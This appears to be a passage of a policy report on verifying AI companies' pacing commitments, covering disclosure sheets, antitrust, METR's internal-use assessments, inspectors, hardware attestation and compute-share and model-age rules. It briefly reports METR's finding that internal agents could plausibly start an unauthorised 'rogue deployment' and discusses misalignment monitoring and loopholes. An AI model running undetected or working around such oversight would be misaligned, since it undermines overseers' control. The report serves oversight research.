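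### Whether openness speeds up the race

A company that learns it is behind may try harder to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of this danger, in which the risk increases as competitors know more about one another's capabilities.

In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care finishes first. The winning team's AI works safely with a probability equal to that team's level of care, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

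Suppose two teams have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both do best with a care level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know both capabilities, the leader can take only as much care as the size of its lead, because with any more the other team could overtake it by being reckless. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the leader's average care is one third and the chance of disaster rises to about 67 percent.

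The risk of disaster depends heavily on the size of the lead. A team that knows it is ahead by 0.8 can choose a care level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.05, the chance is 95 percent. In this model, the harm therefore comes from news that the race is close, and by most accounts the race between OpenAI and Anthropic is close.

But the teams in the model race only once and have promised each other nothing. They can use information to judge how fast they need to go, but not to hold back together, because they have no agreement to uphold. Companies with a pacing agreement would use the same information to check that the others were keeping it. The model also concerns what teams know about capability, whereas a pacing partner mainly needs to know how the others are behaving. If a company reports that no unreleased model wrote any of its training code, its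 rivals learn that it kept a promise without learning how far ahead it is.

Charnock and colleagues consider the risk of intensifying the race minimal because more transparency also improves oversight of each company's safety practices. This reply is weak, since a well-supervised company can still speed up in response to a rival. They also advise companies to give figures on computing power to regulators or other trusted outsiders if publishing them might intensify the race, which is a better answer. Kokotajlo's view that the companies are already racing about as hard as they can would make the objection less important, though it would also mean that they have little restraint to lose. The safest course is to publish figures about conduct and keep test scores for the strongest internal models confidential, although some measures, such as the share of computing power that agents use, reveal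 a little about both conduct and capability.

### Why rivals can't simply tell each other

Companies could avoid these disclosure schemes by sharing their plans privately, but competition law makes that risky. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar ban. A launch date can matter to competitors as much as a price. If two laboratories tell each other that neither will launch before June, both can keep charging for their old models without fear of losing customers to a better one. A court could treat the exchange as evidence that they had agreed to withhold their products.

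The exchange may be illegal even without such an agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had given one another their latest prices on request, though they had not agreed to charge any particular price. A small number of sellers dominated that market, which made the exchange more likely to affect prices, and even fewer companies sell frontier AI.

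Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 a professional society argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. Laboratories can share accident warnings or research on safeguards with much less legal risk, because that information has little to do with when they will launch or what they will charge.

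Reporting to a regulator reduces the antitrust danger because each company reports separately, under a legal duty, and does not need to agree on anything with its competitors. The regulator can keep launch plans confidential and publish only what the companies have already done. Reporting would not make the pacing agreement itself legal, however. The companies would need a law or some other government approval for that, which is why Amodei's proposal calls for government help. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

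A private collector, such as an auditing firm, offers less protection, because courts consider what information reaches competitors, not just who passes it on. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that circulates data among meat processors. Federal guidance for health care, which other industries also relied on, used to treat such surveys as safe if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. The frontier laboratories would have struggled to meet it anyway, because there are barely enough of them and three months is a long time in their business.

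Averages also hide less when there are few contributors. Suppose a collector reports that agents use an average of 30 percent of research computing power at five laboratories, weighting each equally. A laboratory whose own figure is 20 percent can work out that the other four average 32.5 percent, but not whether any of them has exceeded a promised limit of 35 percent. A collector would do better to report only whether each laboratory has stayed within its limit.

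### A sample disclosure sheet

Suppose a company called Larkfield has made three public promises. It will not release its next model before March 1, 2027. No unreleased model will write or change the code that trains its frontier models. AI agents working without human steering will use at most 20 percent of its research computing power. In mid-January 2027, Larkfield publishes this sheet for the last quarter of 2026.

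| Line | Larkfield's entry | Could a rival use it to confirm a promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models in internal use | One, since November 9 | Partly: it shows when a breach could have begun |
| How that model compares with public ones | Confidential; filed with the regulator | No, and publishing it might speed up the race |
| Tasks it performs | Testing security, finding faults in customer software, drafting documents | Partly: training code is absent, but the list is general |
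| Changes to frontier training code that it wrote | None out of 3,900 | **Yes**, the promise about training code |
| Changes to training code that a human expert reviewed | 72 percent | No: it concerns oversight |
| Research computing power used by agents without human steering | 17 percent | **Yes**, the 20 percent limit |
| Safeguards | Logging of all sessions, automated monitoring, human approval for access to weights | No |
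| Staff with access | About 300 | No, though it suggests how many people might notice a breach |
| Planned launch date of the next model | Filed with the regulator | No, and rivals don't need it, because they can watch for the launch |

Most of the sheet would help a regulator or a worried citizen more than a competitor. Readers can use two of its lines to confirm that Larkfield kept a promise, because Larkfield stated its promises as quantities and then reported the same quantities. If Larkfield had promised to automate its research "responsibly", readers could not have confirmed that from any line.

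Both lines still depend on definitions. If Larkfield counts an agent as unsteered only after an hour without human input, and a rival does so after ten minutes, their percentages are not comparable. An unreleased model could also work out an improvement to the training code that a researcher or an older public model then types in. Larkfield could then truthfully report that the unreleased model had written none of the 3,900 changes, even if it had produced the ideas for half of them. A less scrupulous company could let the model write the code and still report zero, and readers could not detect this from the sheet.

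## Checking what companies say about internal use

A rival reading Larkfield's sheet could not check the claim that no unreleased model wrote any of the 3,900 changes to Larkfield's training code, but an assessor with access to Larkfield's records could. Suppose an unreleased model had written 195 of the changes, or 5 percent. If the assessor picked 60 changes at random and traced each one to its author, the chance of finding at least one by the model would be about 95 percent. If the model had written only 20, the assessor would have to trace more than 500 changes for the same chance. The assessor needs logs that show who or what wrote each change, and has to be free to report the result.

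### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a version of this with four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Between February 16 and March 16, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast they were making progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, it wrote a public report on all four. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

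The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling the public. It could also redact or anonymise facts about itself, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and explains that its work depends on good relations with them.

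Those were reasonable concessions for a pilot study of safety, but they would ruin an inspection under a pacing agreement. Rivals would want the comparisons most of all. A company that expected a bad result could withdraw, and readers would see a report on three companies without knowing that a fourth had dropped out. The parties could prevent this by naming the participants at the start and treating withdrawal as a breach.

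The report was also slow to appear, as METR published it on May 19, 92 days after the assessment window opened. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview during that window, and by May 19 the public had known about the model for six weeks. The method is still suited to checking internal use, because it doesn't depend on a launch. METR's *Progress Report* argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of a single model at its release.

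### What the public versions left out

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

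METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The study examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research, the subject that matters most for pacing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

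*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and the dates on which models became available to most employees. A rival could use those dates to work out when a breach might have begun. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase.

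Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

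Besides the redactions, uncertain measurements make checking difficult. METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If Anthropic had promised its rivals not to speed up by more than half, METR could not have told them with confidence whether Anthropic had kept the promise, even with every document. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out this range and gives only the figure of around twice as fast as a year earlier.

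Small differences in wording can also matter. Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but still short of a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Some commitments in Anthropic's safety framework depend on such a doubling, so a rival would care a great deal whether the true figure was above or below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

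On both subjects, the private material was less reassuring than the public version. Two examples from one company's report don't prove a pattern, and outsiders know about them only because Anthropic let METR see the private version. Still, a rival would be wise to assume a redacted report is the most favourable account the company could honestly give.

Outside review can also improve what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

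### Employees who could speak up

Whistleblowers can expose a breach of a flat ban more easily than a breach of a percentage limit. An engineer who sees an unreleased model writing training code knows, without access to company-wide records, that Larkfield has broken its promise. But few employees would know whether agents were using 17 percent of the research computing power or 27. METR's interviews at Anthropic show how little staff can tell about the whole company from their own work. Brinsa reports that those interviewed had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, and that one named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR thought the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

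Employees who report on their company's internal use of AI have incomplete protection today. California protects some employees who report dangers or violations of the law to officials, but breaking a promise to a rival company may not count as either. A pacing agreement could fill this gap if each company gave up its right to dismiss or sue anyone who reported a breach to a named neutral body. That body would need only enough information to establish the breach, while an employee who went to a newspaper might reveal far more.

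Rewards for informants might help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same percentage of the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 would be at most $300,000, which is unlikely to tempt a researcher with valuable stock in the company.

An auditor can also question employees without waiting for one to come forward. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company uses its computing power, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. When the auditor chooses people at random, being interviewed doesn't make anyone look suspicious. Larkfield had about 300 employees with access to its unreleased model. If 12 of them knew of a breach, an auditor who interviewed 15 at random would have about a 47 percent chance of interviewing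 at least one who knew. If 50 knew, the chance would be about 94 percent.

That person would still have to tell the truth, and the auditor would have to be free to repeat it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo Research works at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions. Rivals might then learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not what it was.

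### Inspectors who stay

Under whole-lab inspection, inspectors work inside a company long-term and can examine any of its models, training runs and records. They could compare Larkfield's figures with its logs and would notice a new model when staff started using it. They might even find ideas that a researcher had typed in but had got from an unreleased model. In his September essay, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei called such evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

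Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

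OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a research group) and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The arrangement also seems unlikely to resolve many questions about pacing, because these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Even if Apollo found that no model had worked against OpenAI, rivals wouldn't know how much of OpenAI's research the models had done.

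Gyges dismisses the idea that METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic, objecting that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Rivals would have good reason to worry about these connections and might insist on helping to choose the inspectors.

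An outside evaluator like METR needs less authority under a pacing agreement than a bank supervisor does, because rival companies would do the punishing. If Anthropic threw METR out, the other companies would notice and could treat the expulsion as a breach. They would find it harder to respond if Anthropic turned down METR's requests one at a time. Anthropic was entitled to do that during METR's study, though METR got more access than it had expected.

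At the staffing rate of METR's study, watching five companies continuously would take about 13 people. That number looks manageable, but finding 13 people who are skilled enough may be harder. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

Inspecting a whole lab exposes more of a company's secrets than any other check. Inspectors could learn its training methods and its plans, and might later work for a competitor. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI to help with audits, because people can wipe an AI's memory afterwards. Rivals would then have to trust the AI, and they might not if the company under inspection had built it.

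### Proof of what the chips were doing

Larkfield's claim that agents used 17 percent of its research computing power is about what its chips were doing, so evidence from the chips could support it. The AI Futures Project mentions several technical methods that might provide such evidence.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program and signs a statement identifying that program. Anyone who trusts the chipmaker can check the signature. Larkfield could use this to show that particular chips had run a model with a particular hash, without giving anyone the model.

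A company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the entries in a confidential log add up to less than 20 percent without revealing any of them. It would still have to show that the log was accurate. Proving every step of a large model's computation this way would take far more computing power than the computation itself, so the method is better suited to checking totals than to checking training runs.

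A network tap records the data that passes between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, whereas much smaller groups of chips can answer customers' questions, so a tap can help distinguish training from everyday use. It is much less useful for distinguishing an agent that does research from one that works for a customer, because both generate text. Reinforcement learning also looks partly like everyday use, because the model has to produce many answers before it can learn from them.

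In principle, these methods could confirm a figure while revealing very little else. But they cover only the chips a company admits to having, and an auditor would need purchase records and electricity bills to look for others. Trusted execution environments are already on sale, but the AI Futures Project treats a full system for verifying how computing power is used as something companies or governments still have to develop. It expects government-backed embedded auditors to be enough within one country. Software-based proofs would add protection that a company could probably defeat only by tampering with its own hardware. Countries checking on one another would need more robust equipment.

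### A minimum share for customers

Companies could reduce the need for these checks by making promises that are easier to audit. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring each company to use a minimum share of its computing power, such as 70 percent, to run models for outside customers. An auditor would only have to decide whether the work was for a customer, not what counts as research.

The rule would severely limit some companies. Epoch AI estimates that about 40 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing power for research and customers in 2025 went to customers. Raising that to 70 percent would halve the share left for everything else, from 60 percent to 30. At 100 percent, the rule would amount to a pause, because the company would have no computing power left for training.

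The table shows some ways around the rule. The AI Futures Project identifies the first two and proposes bans to prevent them. The others follow from how an agreement might define "customer" or "share".

| Way around the rule | What would close it | What an auditor would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses the model to generate training data and sells it back | A ban on buying AI-generated data | Contracts with suppliers, and the origin of training data |
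| The company trains new models on its customers' conversations | A ban on training with customer data | The contents of training sets |
| A friendly firm poses as a customer and does the company's research | Counting only independent customers | Who owns the biggest customers, and what they pay |
| Old chips serve customers while the newest ones do research | Measuring computing capacity instead of counting chips | An inventory of chips and their uses |
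| The company does research on chips rented under another name | Counting all computing power it pays for or controls | Cloud contracts and payments |

The period over which an auditor measures the share matters too. If 70 percent were a yearly average, a company could use all its computing power for research for more than three and a half months and serve customers for the rest of the year. It could train a new model during the research months. A daily minimum would prevent this, though the auditor would need detailed usage logs.

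A company could also speed up its research without breaking the rule. If it had 100 units of computing power, it could use 30 for purposes other than serving customers, and if it doubled its total to 200, it could use 60. Its researchers would also get more out of each unit as their models improved. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that the government measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the minimum, so auditors would also have to see test results for internal models.

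It would reserve another 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company had to publish, with limited exceptions. Only 5 percent would remain for capabilities work. Rivals could read the published research themselves, and a company that used this share to improve its models would pay for all the work while its competitors got the results for free. But safety researchers might avoid working with the company's latest code to keep it secret, which would make their research less useful. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5 percent and allow some redactions while companies and auditors worked out the details.

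### Only models at least nine months old

Another rule from the AI Futures Project would allow companies to use AI to conduct or assist AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier.

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2026, and Anthropic had finished training Mythos Preview on February 24, the day its staff got access. Its researchers could not have used the model for AI research until late November, nine months after training ended. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, on June 9, more than five months before that. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap". The rule would not force a company to release a model, but a company that couldn't yet use a new model for research would have less reason to keep it to itself. If the company released the model, rivals could test for themselves what its researchers would be allowed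 to use once the nine months were up.

A company could prove a model's age without showing anyone the model. When training ended, it would deposit a hash of the weights with a neutral body, and an auditor would later compare that hash with the hash of the model researchers were using. The company couldn't backdate the deposit, and the hash would reveal nothing about how the model worked.

The parties would have to decide whether further training restarts the nine months. If any change did, a company would have to stop using a model for research after even a small safety fix. If changes didn't count, it could deposit a half-trained model and finish training it later. The strict rule is easier to check because every change to the weights alters the hash. But even under that rule, a company could make an old model more useful by giving it better tools or more computing power for each answer.

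An auditor would have more trouble deciding which uses count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice. The auditor would have to see what staff asked newer models to do and what the models produced, which would reveal much more than a count of chips. Ideally, the rule would make exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but the AI Futures Project would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. With an exception for testing, a company could have a new model write real training code and call it a test. Without exceptions, safety researchers would have to use older models.

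Researchers could also consult a newer public model from a personal account at home, which company logs wouldn't show. It would be hard to do this on a large scale without colleagues noticing, though a few good ideas from the model might matter.

Whistleblowers would be more useful under the nine-month rule than under the customer-share rule. A researcher who saw a colleague using a two-month-old model to write training code would recognise the breach at once, but few employees would know what share of the company's computing power went to customers.

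The nine-month rule would also burden companies less if AI turned out to contribute little to research. The AI Futures Project expects the rule to slow progress most if AI systems start improving their successors quickly, so people who doubt this will happen may be willing to accept it. If Google DeepMind was right in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, the company would have given up little by agreeing to such a rule then.
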